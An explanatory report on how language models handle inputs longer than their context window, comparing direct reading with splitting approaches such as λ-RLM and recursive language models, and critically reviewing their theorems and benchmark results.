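# Language models and inputs longer than their context window: does splitting the input beat reading it directly?

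## What a context window is and what happens when the input exceeds it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Each model has a limit on how much text it can take in per call. People often want to use models on longer inputs, such as a whole company's code, the filings in a long lawsuit, or weeks of records from an automated agent. They have two broad choices. Direct inference means giving the model the whole input in a single call, which for a very long input requires a model with a very high limit. Decomposition means cutting the input into pieces, processing them in separate calls and merging the results.

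Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) reported in *Recursive Language Models* that a system in which the model splits up its own input beat direct inference even on inputs that would have fit in the context window. If that holds, decomposition is more than a stopgap for models whose limit is too low. Subquadratic, which builds models with very high limits, granted in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that going over an input in many passes often gives better answers, but objected that it is slow and expensive and can still miss things.

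### Tokens and the window

Text is measured in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and a long word is split into several tokens, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. For Google's Gemini models, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens are about 600,000 to 800,000 words, or six to eight novels of 100,000 words each. Other companies' models divide text somewhat differently, so their token counts are only roughly comparable.

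The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in during one call, which Zhang and colleagues write as K. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines it as all the text the model can draw on while generating a response, including the response itself. A document also has to share the window with text the user never typed. Applications put their own instructions before the user's message, often with descriptions of the available tools, and in a conversation they usually resend the entire history on every turn.

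Why have a limit at all? The reasons in Product Talk's *Context Rot* are compute, memory and the length of the inputs that developers use in training. Most of the growth in compute comes from attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the others. In the standard design, dense attention, the model computes a weight for each token paired with every token before it. A thousand tokens make about half a million pairs, and a million tokens make about 500 billion. The input has grown a thousandfold and the work a millionfold, which is what people mean when they call the cost quadratic: it grows with the square of the length. (Some newer designs relate each token to only a selection of the others, and Subquadratic reports that the cost of its own design grows in simple proportion to length.)

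Memory use grows more slowly than computation. The model stores a set of intermediate values for each token, so ten times the tokens need ten times the storage. Training also limits the usable input length, because a model becomes good at using distant text only if its training includes long inputs. With dense attention, the computation for each of those inputs grows with the square of its length. Developers can extend a finished model to inputs longer than those it was trained on, but its accuracy on them isn't guaranteed.

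### Advertised window, usable length, output length

Not all of a model's advertised context window is available for a document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. The input and output limits add up to the full window, so the maximum input is about 12% smaller than the advertised window.

Zhang and colleagues give the window of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, as 272,000 tokens, a figure that recurs in the research. It is probably an input limit, produced by the same subtraction. GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, had a window of 400,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. That leaves 272,000 for input.

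Products can also run a model with a context window below its maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI raised the default window for GPT-6.1 Sol in its coding tool Codex from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens, although the model can handle up to a million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Android Authority criticized Google for saying too little about the gap between a Gemini model's window and the Gemini chat app's.

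A model's usable length, the input length up to which its accuracy holds, is often much shorter than its context window. Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, even when the input fits in the window, an effect called context rot. Anthropic warns its customers that more context "isn't automatically better". In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a guide for Anthropic's developers, He (2026) noted that an agent may get less out of its context well before it reaches the hard limit. OpenAI's specifications for GPT-6 Astra don't include a usable length. A single number might not mean much, since Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that usable length depends on the task, with accuracy falling at shorter lengths on harder tasks.

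People often forget to account for the length of the output. A name or a date takes only a few tokens, but a translation of a book is about as long as the book. Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, but the input, the model's reasoning and the output all share one window of about that size. An input of 900,000 tokens therefore leaves fewer than 150,000 for reasoning and output. Firebase AI Logic, Google's toolkit for app developers, limits the same model's output to 65,536 tokens.

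### What to do with an input longer than K

The simplest way to handle an input that exceeds the window is to refuse it, so the service returns an error and the user gets no answer. Zhang and colleagues ran into this when they gave GPT-5 collections of 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, roughly 22 to 40 times its window, and the plain model scored zero.

Truncation means dropping whatever does not fit, usually the beginning or the end of the input. It requires no extra computation, but the model always returns an answer, even when the sentence needed to answer correctly was dropped, so returning an error message is arguably safer.

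Retrieval means searching the input for passages that seem relevant to the question and putting only those in the window. The search can be as simple as ranking passages by the words they share with the question. Zhang and colleagues tested BM25, a standard formula for this, as one of their baselines. Retrieval works to the extent that the relevant passages are few and can be recognized from their wording.

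Compaction means replacing earlier text with a summary when the window fills up. Anthropic recommends it as the main strategy for long conversations and long-running agents. To process a large set of documents, a program can load them one after another, have a model summarize them when the window is full, and continue from the summary. Zhang and colleagues object that compaction assumes it is safe to discard some early details before anyone knows which ones the answer will need.

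Offloading stores the input outside the context window, in a file or a program variable, and the model inspects it with code. It can check how long the text is, print the first hundred lines, or search for a name. Only what the code prints enters the window. The full text stays intact, so the model can search again if its first search misses something.

Finally, decomposition passes the whole input through a model over several calls. To count the complaints in ten million tokens of customer messages, for example, a program can cut the text into 50 pieces of 200,000 tokens and make a leaf call on each. A leaf call is a model call on a piece that the program will not cut any further. A merge step then combines the partial results. In this case ordinary code can add up the 50 counts, but in other tasks the merge needs a model, such as when 50 partial summaries must be turned into one.

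The program that applies these methods around a model is called a scaffold, and real scaffolds mix the methods freely. For instance, the recursive language model of Zhang and colleagues offloads the input, then lets the model write code to decompose it. When a scaffold like that beats direct inference, the gain could come from either the offloading or the decomposition, and final scores alone don't show which.

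When an input fits in the window, Google Cloud's *Long context* now recommends putting in all of the tokens by default, though the older workarounds "are still relevant in certain cases".

### How the work grows with the input

Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work. Zhang and colleagues sort tasks by how the work grows as the input gets longer, and this distinction affects nearly every comparison between splitting an input and reading it directly.

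In a constant task, the amount of relevant text stays the same as the input grows. For example, only one message is needed to answer "Which message mentions order number 48213?", whether the file holds 10,000 messages or a million. The standard test of this kind is the needle in a haystack, which hides a phrase or a number in a large amount of unrelated text. A constant task can still be hard. Zhang and colleagues also used BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but the number of relevant documents stays the same however many others surround them.

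Counting the messages that complain about late delivery is a linear task, because each message has to be read and labeled, and twice as many messages need twice as many labels. In OOLONG, a benchmark that several later experiments rely on, the model likewise has to classify nearly every line of a long list and then answer a question about the totals.

Finding which pairs of messages describe the same fault is a quadratic task, because doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten thousand messages form 49,995,000 pairs, and twenty thousand form 199,990,000. Zhang and colleagues built a test of this kind, OOLONG-Pairs, by writing 20 new queries over the OOLONG data.

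Dense attention computes weights between every pair of tokens, but this does not ensure that direct inference handles the quadratic case, in which the model must judge each of 50 million pairs of messages on the user's question. The answer may also be too long to write in one call. If one pair in a thousand matches, the list has about 50,000 entries. At ten tokens per entry, that is 500,000 tokens, nearly four times GPT-6 Astra's output limit for one call.

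The methods for long inputs also differ in how well they handle the three questions about the messages. Retrieval suits the order number but helps little with the count, where every message is relevant. Compaction can manage the count, because a summary can carry a running total, but it is badly suited to the pairs, because any detail it drops might have matched something later on. Decomposition handles the count well, since the partial counts are easy to merge, but it has trouble with the pairs, because most of them are split across pieces. If the program divides the file into ten pieces of 1,000 messages, only about a tenth of all the pairs lie inside a single piece. To cover the rest, it has to compare every piece with every other, which takes 45 more calls.

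### Window sizes and prices in late 2026

A window of about a million tokens is now common among the leading models, close to four times GPT-5's 272,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that figure for a September 2026 model, and a reseller, NEAR AI Cloud, lists the same for its successor, Fable 5.2, according to EconoTimes (2026). A few smaller companies have announced or offer much larger windows. Subquadratic offers four million tokens. Gibson (2026), in *SA’s Refiant debuts long-context AI models*, reported ten million for the South African start-up Refiant's Protea models. Mirendil (2026) announced ten million for its model Fern, though access was still "coming soon" in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

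| Model | Tokens | Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 272,000 | Probably input only | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | At most 922,000 for input | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon | 1,048,576 | Input limit | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | Output up to 128,000 | Anthropic |
| SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | Released December 2, 2026 | Subquadratic |
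| Protea | 10,000,000 | Released July 2026 | Gibson |
| Fern | 10,000,000 | Not yet open to users in mid-November 2026 | Mirendil |

These are all advertised windows. A model with a window of ten million tokens may or may not be accurate at ten million.

Filling a window costs money each time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens, so reading ten million tokens once costs $80, not including output. Asking again about the same text costs $0.20 per million tokens if the service still has it in a cache.

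Under OpenAI's pricing for GPT-6 Astra, a long input costs less to read in small pieces. Input costs $10 per million tokens, but the rate doubles for the entire request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A 900,000-token document therefore costs $18 to read in one call and $9 in four calls of 225,000 tokens, plus a little for repeating the instructions. The saving can disappear if the scaffold reads the same text several times, as it would for the pairs of messages.

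Larger context windows accept longer inputs, but they still have a limit. Zhang and colleagues expect long-running tasks to involve tens or even hundreds of millions of tokens, more than any window in the table can hold. Which method gives more correct answers for an input many times longer than K, and at what cost?

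## The theoretical case: splitting turns exponential decay into power-law decay

The most formal argument for splitting the input accompanies λ-RLM, a scaffold released in March 2026. According to this argument, a model that reads a whole input at once loses accuracy exponentially as the input grows, while the same model reading it in pieces loses accuracy far more slowly, and on some tasks not at all. The argument is supported by theorems and by trials on nine models.

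λ-RLM is a variant of the recursive language model (RLM) of Zhang and colleagues, in which the model writes its own program for inspecting the input and calling models on parts of it. The λ-RLM developers see that freedom as the weak point. The program may contain errors or keep calling itself without end, and nobody can tell beforehand what a run will cost. Their project page, lambda-calculus-LLM's *Give LLMs recursion with rules*, describes long context as "a control-flow problem" as well as a memory problem. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. In λ-RLM a fixed program handles it, and the model mostly just reads pieces of text that are small enough for it.

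The λ in the name refers to the λ-calculus, a formal language for defining and applying functions. The developers use it to write the whole system as one function that calls itself.

### How λ-RLM processes an input

λ-RLM starts by offloading the input, as an RLM does. Ordinary code then measures the input's length and copies a short preview from its beginning. The model sees only the length and the preview, and in a single call it picks one of six task types from a menu. That choice determines what the model will do with each piece and how the program will merge the results.

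| Task type | What the model does | Merge step |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Reads the pieces whose previews look relevant | Code keeps the best answer |
| Classify | Labels the items in every piece | Code joins the lists of labels |
| Aggregate | Produces a partial result for every piece, such as a count | Code merges the partial results |
| Pairwise | Labels the items in every piece | Code forms the matching pairs |
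| Summarize | Summarizes every piece | The model turns the joined summaries into one |
| Multi-hop (facts from several places) | Extracts evidence from the pieces whose previews look relevant | The model writes an answer from the evidence |

The planner, which is ordinary code and makes no model calls, then chooses k, the number of pieces each cut produces, and τ, the largest piece the model will read without further cutting. It bases these choices on the input's length, the model's context window, the price of tokens and a target accuracy, which the developers set at 80% in their trials.

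The program then runs three operations. Split cuts the input into k pieces, map applies the same procedure to each piece, and reduce merges the results. If P is the input, |P| its length, M the model and ⊕ the merge rule, the whole procedure f is:

- f(P) = M(P), if |P| is at most τ;
- f(P) = ⊕(f(P₁), f(P₂), …, f(Pₖ)), otherwise.

A piece still longer than τ goes through the second line again, so the program keeps cutting until every piece is short enough for a leaf call. If the whole input fits in the window, however, the algorithm skips the cutting and makes a single direct call.

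The developers trace one run on OOLONG, the benchmark in which a model has to classify nearly every line of a long list. The input contains 1,000 questions and is 131,000 tokens long, while the model's context window holds 32,000. The model has to decide whether questions asking for a description are less common than questions asking for a number.

1. The model picks "aggregate" from the menu, which takes one call.
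2. The planner chooses five pieces of about 26,000 tokens each and a merge rule that adds up counts. It predicts six calls in total and a cost of $0.17.
3. Code cuts the input, and the model counts the categories in each piece, which takes five calls. In the first piece it finds 45 description questions and 52 numeric ones.
4. Code adds the five sets of counts and gets 200 description questions and 240 numeric ones, so descriptions are less common. That is the correct answer.

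According to the developers, an RLM spent $1.12 on the same task and got it wrong.

The pairwise plan avoids calling the model to compare every piece with every other. The model labels each item separately, and code then picks out the items that meet the condition and lists every pair of them. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the input length, but listing them in code takes very little computation, and the number of model calls grows only in proportion to the length. This works when a label per item is enough to decide whether two items match. It may not be enough if the model has to read two messages side by side to see that they describe the same fault.

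The search and multi-hop plans can miss relevant text, as retrieval can. Code discards pieces whose openings seem irrelevant, so a piece whose important sentence comes late may never reach the model.

Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, describe λ-RLM as a deterministic pipeline with a fixed structure and no access to tools. They prefer a design in which a model writes a new splitting script for each task. The λ-RLM developers don't claim that their set of operations is complete, and they expect users to add to it. But the theorems depend on the fixed structure, which makes it possible to calculate the number of calls before the run begins.

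### The assumptions

For direct inference, the developers use the formula

A(n) = A₀ · ρ^(n/K).

Here n is the length of the input in tokens, K is the context window, and A(n) is the probability of a correct answer. A₀ is the accuracy on a very short input. The number ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, is the share of accuracy that remains after each additional K tokens. If A₀ is 0.95 and ρ is 0.8, accuracy is 76% when the input fills the window, 61% at twice that length and about 10% at ten times. This is exponential decay because adding a fixed number of tokens always multiplies accuracy by the same factor.

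The developers state this formula in their accuracy theorem but don't derive it, and their proof covers only λ-RLM. The formula also extends past n = K, where the input no longer fits in one call. There it describes a hypothetical model whose accuracy keeps declining smoothly, whereas a real model returns an error or reads a truncated input.

The theorems about λ-RLM rely on five assumptions. The first three concern running time and cost: the model finishes on any input that fits its window (A1), the code operations always finish and give the same result for the same input (A2), and a longer call never costs less than a shorter one (A3).

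The accuracy results depend on the other two assumptions. Assumption A4 is that a single call's accuracy never rises as its input gets longer, up to the window's limit. This is the weakest form of context rot, since it allows accuracy to decay exponentially, decline gently, drop suddenly near the limit or not fall at all. Splitting can help because, under A4, the model is at least as accurate on a short piece as on a long one.

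Assumption A5 gives the merge step a fixed reliability, A⊕, which is the probability that it produces the correct answer when all the partial results are correct. A⊕ is 1 when code adds up counts, but it is probably lower when a model combines 50 summaries into one, because the model may leave out something important.

The proof also assumes that leaf calls on separate pieces succeed or fail independently. The developers use this assumption in the proof but don't list it with the others. It could easily be false in practice. For example, a model that misunderstands what counts as a "description" question will make the same mistake in all five pieces.

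### The theorems

Theorem 1 is about termination. Every cut produces pieces shorter than the text it was applied to, so the program must eventually reach pieces no longer than τ and stop. The number of rounds of cutting is the recursion depth d, which equals log_k(n/τ) rounded up to a whole number. Each round multiplies the number of pieces by k, which makes k^d leaf calls. Adding the call that picks the task type gives

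N = k^d + 1.

In the trace, k is 5 and d is 1, so the program makes six calls. The rounding can add many calls. With the same k and τ, an input of 140,000 tokens would be slightly too long for five pieces of 26,000, so the program would cut each piece again and make 25 leaf calls on about 5,600 tokens each. The planner could avoid this by choosing a different k. The count excludes any calls that a model makes during merging. An RLM offers no comparable guarantee, because the model may write code that calls the model again on a text as long as the original.

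Theorem 2 bounds the cost of processing an input of length n, which equals the cost of processing k inputs of length n/k plus one merge. If code does the merging at no cost, the total is at most (nk/τ) · C(τ), where C(τ) is the price of one leaf call. For fixed k and τ, this bound grows linearly with n. The extra factor k allows for the rounding just described. Another theorem shows that k = 2 is cheapest under a simple pricing model, although the planner chose k = 5 in the trace.

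Theorem 3 is the central one. It gives λ-RLM's accuracy in four cases, with A(τ) standing for the accuracy of one leaf call:

1. **No cutting (d = 0).** The model reads the input in one call, and accuracy is A(τ).
2. **Cutting, with imperfect leaves.** Accuracy is at least A(τ)^(nk/τ) · A⊕^d. The developers take the worst case, in which the final answer is correct only if every leaf is correct and every round of merging preserves the answer. They multiply the probabilities together, using nk/τ as the largest number of leaves that rounding can produce.
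3. **Cutting, with perfect leaves.** Only merging can go wrong, so accuracy is at least A⊕^d.
4. **Decomposable tasks.** Each question depends on a single leaf, and the merge step never makes a mistake. Accuracy per question is A(τ), however long the input.

Finding the delivery date in each of 10,000 separate messages is a decomposable task. Getting the date in message 48 right doesn't depend on the other 9,999 messages. But if the user will accept only a perfect list of dates, the task falls under the second case.

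From Theorem 3 the developers draw Corollary 5, about what happens as n grows without limit while the model and its window stay the same. Direct inference decays exponentially toward zero. For λ-RLM in the worst case, they give a floor that falls as n^(−c), with

c = −log_k(A(τ) · A⊕).

This is power-law decay because the lower bound on accuracy is multiplied by A(τ) · A⊕ each time the input becomes k times longer, or each time it doubles if k = 2. For decomposable tasks, accuracy stays at or above A(τ).

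The difference becomes enormous at great lengths. Suppose that A₀ is 1 and ρ is 0.9, so direct inference keeps 90% of its accuracy for each window's worth of text. Suppose also that λ-RLM cuts in two at every step, uses leaves as long as the window, gets each leaf right 90% of the time and merges without error. The developers' formulas then give these accuracies:

| Input length | Direct inference | λ-RLM, worst case | λ-RLM, decomposable task |
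|---|---|---|---|
| 1 window | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 16 windows | 19% | 59% | 90% |
| 64 windows | 0.1% | 48% | 90% |
| 1,024 windows | practically 0% | 31% | 90% |

The developers consider this contrast decisive because an exponential curve eventually falls below any power law. A better model has a higher A₀ or a ρ closer to 1, and a larger window stretches the curve. But on their account, splitting must still win at some length, and improving the model only increases that length. They don't calculate this length for any real model. A user with a particular document would need to know it, and it depends on ρ, which they don't estimate.

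### Trials on nine models

The developers tested λ-RLM against direct inference and the original RLM on nine open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. The models range from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In both scaffolds, the same model made the top-level decisions and the leaf calls. They ran each configuration twice and averaged the results.

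They used four tasks:

- **S-NIAH**, a needle-in-a-haystack test and so a constant task, with 100 examples.
- **OOLONG**, a linear task, with 50 examples.
- **OOLONG-Pairs**, a quadratic task, with 20 examples.
- **CodeQA**, with 23 questions about collections of program code.

Inputs for the first three ran from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in five length groups. CodeQA inputs ran from 23,000 to 4.2 million.

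λ-RLM beat the RLM in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a figure that lambda-calculus-LLM's *λ-RLM*, the page for the released code, also gives. Both scaffolds beat direct inference in all 36. Averaged over the four tasks, the scores in percent were as follows.

| Model | Window | Direct | RLM | λ-RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32K | 6.1 | 13.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 128K | 17.6 | 31.6 | 49.9 |
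| Qwen3-235B | 128K | 25.0 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | 6.9 | 13.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 128K | 20.0 | 36.1 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128K | 27.2 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32K | 5.3 | 9.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 64K | 16.6 | 28.1 | 45.3 |
| Codestral-22B | 32K | 14.6 | 37.5 | 44.6 |

The weakest models gained the most from the fixed program. Qwen3-8B scored 21.9 points higher with λ-RLM than with the RLM, while Llama-3.1-405B scored only 2.6 points higher. The developers think this is because small models are bad at writing the control code that an RLM requires, and λ-RLM doesn't require them to write any. Qwen3-8B with λ-RLM scored within half a point of Llama-3.3-70B with the RLM, and well above Llama-3.1-405B reading the input directly.

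The average gain over the RLM was largest on OOLONG-Pairs, where code does the pairing, at 28.6 points, and smallest on CodeQA, at 10.8 points.

All seven losses to the RLM involved either CodeQA or one of two models, Llama-3.1-405B and Codestral-22B, that the developers rate as strong at coding. On CodeQA, the RLM won with four of the nine models. The developers attribute these wins to strategies that their fixed operations can't express, such as splitting a program between functions or rereading a file. The losing margins were small, between 2.1 and 6.4 points. CodeQA has only 23 questions, so each is worth about four points if all count equally, and these losses are weak evidence that the RLM is better there. The 20-point gains of the small models are much harder to attribute to chance.

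λ-RLM was also faster than the RLM in every combination, by a factor of 3.1 on CodeQA and 6.2 on OOLONG-Pairs on average. An RLM may go through 5 to 12 rounds of writing and running code, whereas λ-RLM runs its program once. With Qwen3-8B, the average time was 57 seconds for λ-RLM, 229 for the RLM and 11 for a direct call.

The times for larger models are puzzling. Llama-3.1-405B took 45 seconds on average when reading the input directly and 35 with λ-RLM, even though the developers describe direct inference as the fastest method. λ-RLM took longer, 61 seconds, with the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same context window. The planner may have cut the inputs differently for the two models because their token prices differ, but the developers don't discuss this.

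They also removed or replaced parts of λ-RLM one at a time, using Qwen3-8B on OOLONG. The full system scored 48.3%.

| Change | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 62 |
| Model writes free-form code | 24.1% | 242 |
| Random number of pieces, from 2 to 100 | 31.5% | 89 |
| Task type always "classify" | 41.2% | 65 |
| Model does the merging | 43.6% | 108 |
| No filtering of pieces | 46.8% | 74 |

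Replacing the fixed operations with free-form code lowered the score the most, but that change turns λ-RLM back into the RLM, and the numbers are identical to the RLM's in the main results. It therefore compares two whole systems and doesn't isolate one part. Choosing the number of pieces at random is more informative because it leaves the rest of the system in place. It lowered the score by 16.8 points, which suggests that how finely a program cuts the input matters a lot. Letting the model do the merging lowered the score by less than 5 points but nearly doubled the time.

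### Do the trials support the theorems?

Qwen3-8B's win with splitting over Llama-3.1-405B reading directly doesn't show that Corollary 5 is right, although the developers say it "validates" the corollary. Corollary 5 is about how accuracy changes with length, and the published scores are averages over all the lengths. Those averages could be the same even if splitting gave the same advantage at 8,000 tokens as at 128,000. To test the corollary, one would have to plot accuracy against length for each method and check which curve fits. The developers ran the trials at five lengths, so they presumably have the data for at least a rough plot.

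The λ-RLM paper labels its experiment with the system's parts as a test at 131,000 tokens. But the full system's results in that experiment, 48.3% and 62.4 seconds, exactly match its averages over all lengths, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

Most of the inputs are also too short to test the argument. Corollary 5 is about inputs that keep growing while the window stays fixed, but the longest inputs in three of the four tasks are only as long as the 128,000-token windows of five of the nine models. Only CodeQA has much longer inputs, up to about 33 times the largest window tested, and λ-RLM had its smallest advantage over the RLM on that task. The million-token windows now common among leading models are about eight times the largest in these trials.

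For those five models, the results also conflict with how the algorithm is supposed to work. λ-RLM should make a direct call when the input fits in the window, so on three of the tasks it should have scored about the same as direct inference. On OOLONG-Pairs, however, Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.2% directly and 64.3% with λ-RLM. Even if the longest inputs ran slightly over the limit and the program split only those, they would make up one of five length groups and could change the average by at most 20 points.

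A manually set context window may explain this. A sample command from lambda-calculus-LLM for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model sets the window to 100,000 tokens, below the model's limit of 128,000. If the developers used a much lower setting in the trials, λ-RLM would have split inputs that the model could have read whole. The results would then be more informative about whether splitting beats direct reading, since neither method would be working with truncated text. It would also mean that the developers tested a different rule from the one they published.

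The direct scores are also hard to interpret because they include inputs that exceeded the model's window. Depending on the model, the developers either cut these inputs off after the first K tokens or counted the answer as wrong. They say they report which treatment each model received, but their table of models doesn't include it. Qwen3-8B has a window of 32,000 tokens, so it could not have read the whole input in two of the five length groups, and part of its 6.1% reflects the treatment of overlong inputs rather than context rot.

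This probably isn't the main cause of the low scores. Llama-3.1-8B has a window four times as large and did hardly better, at 6.9%. That result also counts slightly against the theory, whose formula for direct inference has accuracy falling four times more slowly with length when the window is four times as large. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but these averages show no sign of a strong effect of K.

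The released code raises doubts about which questions the models answered. It loads single-document questions from LongBench-v2, a different benchmark, under the name "oolong", and a set called Sequential-NIAH under the name "sniah". OOLONG-Pairs, the source of λ-RLM's biggest gains, isn't on the list of supported datasets. The code may have changed since the trials, and the trace clearly describes a real OOLONG task, but anyone who runs the published benchmark today won't be repeating the trials as described. Its instructions also cover only the RLM and λ-RLM, not direct inference.

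*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) gives further reason to be careful with the direct baseline. In its experiments on OOLONG and LongBench-v2, the RLM often scored below the plain model on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. In the λ-RLM trials, the RLM beat the plain model every time, mostly on inputs in that same range. The difference could be due to the choice of models, or to a direct baseline in the λ-RLM trials that was weaker than it should have been, which would inflate the gains of both scaffolds.

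The comparison between λ-RLM and the RLM is more reliable, at least for small models. Both scaffolds can handle inputs longer than the context window, so truncation doesn't distort the results, and the gaps are large on every task. This is good evidence that a weak model does better with a fixed splitting program than with one it writes itself. It gives little evidence of how either scaffold's accuracy falls with input length.

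The power law in Corollary 5 depends on how errors in the leaves combine. The corollary counts A(τ) once per round of cutting, but the second case of Theorem 3 counts it once per leaf, and the number of leaves grows in proportion to the input's length. The section on whether errors in the pieces multiply tests which count is right for which tasks.

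## The experimental case: models that write their own splitting program

Zhang and colleagues published experiments on their RLM in December 2025 and revised them in May 2026, but they offer no theorem about its accuracy. The experiments give a model the same inputs directly and through an RLM. With an RLM, the model decides how to split the input, or whether to split it at all, so the RLM scores depend partly on how well the model programs.

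### How an RLM processes an input

Zhang and colleagues use the term "root model" for the model that directs a run. It works in a Python session, where it can run code, see its output and then write more code.

1. The scaffold stores the input in the session as a variable, which is a named value that code can use. It also adds a function that calls a model on any text the code passes to it.
2. The root model receives the question and some facts about the input, such as its length and a short prefix, but not the whole input.
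3. The root model writes code. The code can print an excerpt, search for a word, or cut the input into slices and call a model on each slice in a loop.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The root model gets back only a shortened version of what the code printed.
5. The root model goes on writing code until it has an answer. It then names the variable that holds the answer, and the scaffold returns the contents. (It can also type a short answer directly.)

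The root model's own window fills slowly. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds at most c, the root model has about K/c turns. With GPT-5's 272,000-token window and 5,000 tokens per turn, that is about 54 turns, each of which can start any number of model calls. In most of the experiments, these sub-calls went to ordinary models that couldn't split their text any further (a recursion depth of one).

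In one published run, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens and asked who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town's festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 wrote code that searched for phrases from the question, such as "beauty pageant", and for names it came up with itself, including the Filipino dish dinengdeng. It found a promising passage in the seventh document and passed that document to a sub-call, which found the winner's name. Two more sub-calls confirmed it. The answer was correct, but the run looks more like retrieval than decomposition, because the model read only search snippets and one of the 1,000 documents.

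The model's instructions contain sample programs that cut a text into chunks and query a model about each one, so it doesn't invent its splitting strategies from nothing. When Zhang and colleagues varied these examples, GPT-5's score on OOLONG changed considerably, and sample runs helped even when they were unrelated to the task.

### Differences from an agent that reads the input

Many agents can already run code, search files and hand work to other models, but Zhang and colleagues point to three design choices that many of them lack.

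An RLM keeps the input in a variable, so the root model can split it and pass parts on without reading them. An agent that starts with the input in its context window can't take an input longer than the window, and it has to use compaction once the window is full.

An RLM can also return its answer from a variable, so code can assemble a list of 50,000 entries without the root model having to write it out. An agent that writes its own final answer can't produce one longer than its context window.

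Finally, the code in an RLM can itself call models. To label 10,000 messages in batches of 100, the root model can write a short loop that makes 100 calls. In some other agents, running code and calling another model are separate actions, so the model has to write out each request, which works for a handful of requests but not for thousands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calling models from code is the most important of the three differences.

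### The tasks

The main comparison uses four tasks.

CodeQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about codebases. In one question, the model must choose the correct statement out of four about a 900,000-token codebase for training image models. GPT-5 split the code into parts, used sub-calls to search each part for clues, and combined the clues in one more call.

The festival question comes from BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues used 150 of its questions, each with 1,000 documents that always included the relevant ones.

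OOLONG consists of long lists of general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?", each with a date and a user number. Every question belongs to one of six categories, including numbers, places and people, but the list doesn't give the category. To answer a question about the totals, the model has to work out each one's category from its meaning, which a keyword search can't do reliably. The experiment used 50 of these tasks. A list of 131,000 tokens holds about 3,200 questions.

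OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of list, but the model must find pairs of users. For one of the 20 queries, it must list every pair in which both users have at least one question about a number or a place. The score is F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed.

Zhang and colleagues classify OOLONG-Pairs as quadratic, but that describes the length of the answer more than the work of reading the input. All 20 queries set conditions that each user meets or fails separately, so code can do the pairing once a model has labeled the questions, as in λ-RLM. In one run, 131 users qualified, which makes 8,515 pairs. A plain model has to write out every pair, which takes perhaps 85,000 tokens, while code lists them in a fraction of a second. The task therefore tests whether a system can produce a very long list as well as understand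 a long input, but it doesn't test the harder problem of comparing two messages side by side.

### Main results

The scores below are percentages, and the RLM has one level of sub-calls. When GPT-5 was the root model, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters, was both the root model and the sub-call model.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 direct | GPT-5 RLM | Qwen3-Coder direct | Qwen3-Coder RLM |
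|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

The RLM won every comparison, but the four rows are evidence for different things.

On BrowseComp-Plus, direct inference scored zero because the documents didn't fit in the window. The result shows that an RLM can answer questions about 6 to 11 million tokens, but not how well GPT-5 would do if it could read them all. Zhang and colleagues also ran 20 of the questions with smaller sets of documents. GPT-5's accuracy dropped as they added documents, while the RLM still got all 20 right with 1,000 documents. But at 6,000 to 11,000 tokens per document, only about 25 to 45 documents fit in GPT-5's window, so even 100 are too many for one call.

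CodeQA includes both inputs that fit in the context window and inputs that don't, and the published averages don't separate them. GPT-5 scored 24%, about what it would get by guessing among four answers. Some of those failures probably come from context rot, and others come from inputs over the limit.

The other two tasks are a fairer test of whether splitting beats reading, because their inputs fit in GPT-5's context window. An OOLONG input fills about half of it, and an OOLONG-Pairs input about an eighth. The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is too large to be chance, though the long list accounts for some of it. The 12-point gain on OOLONG is weaker evidence, since it amounts to about six of 50 tasks, but the same gain with Qwen3-Coder makes it somewhat more convincing.

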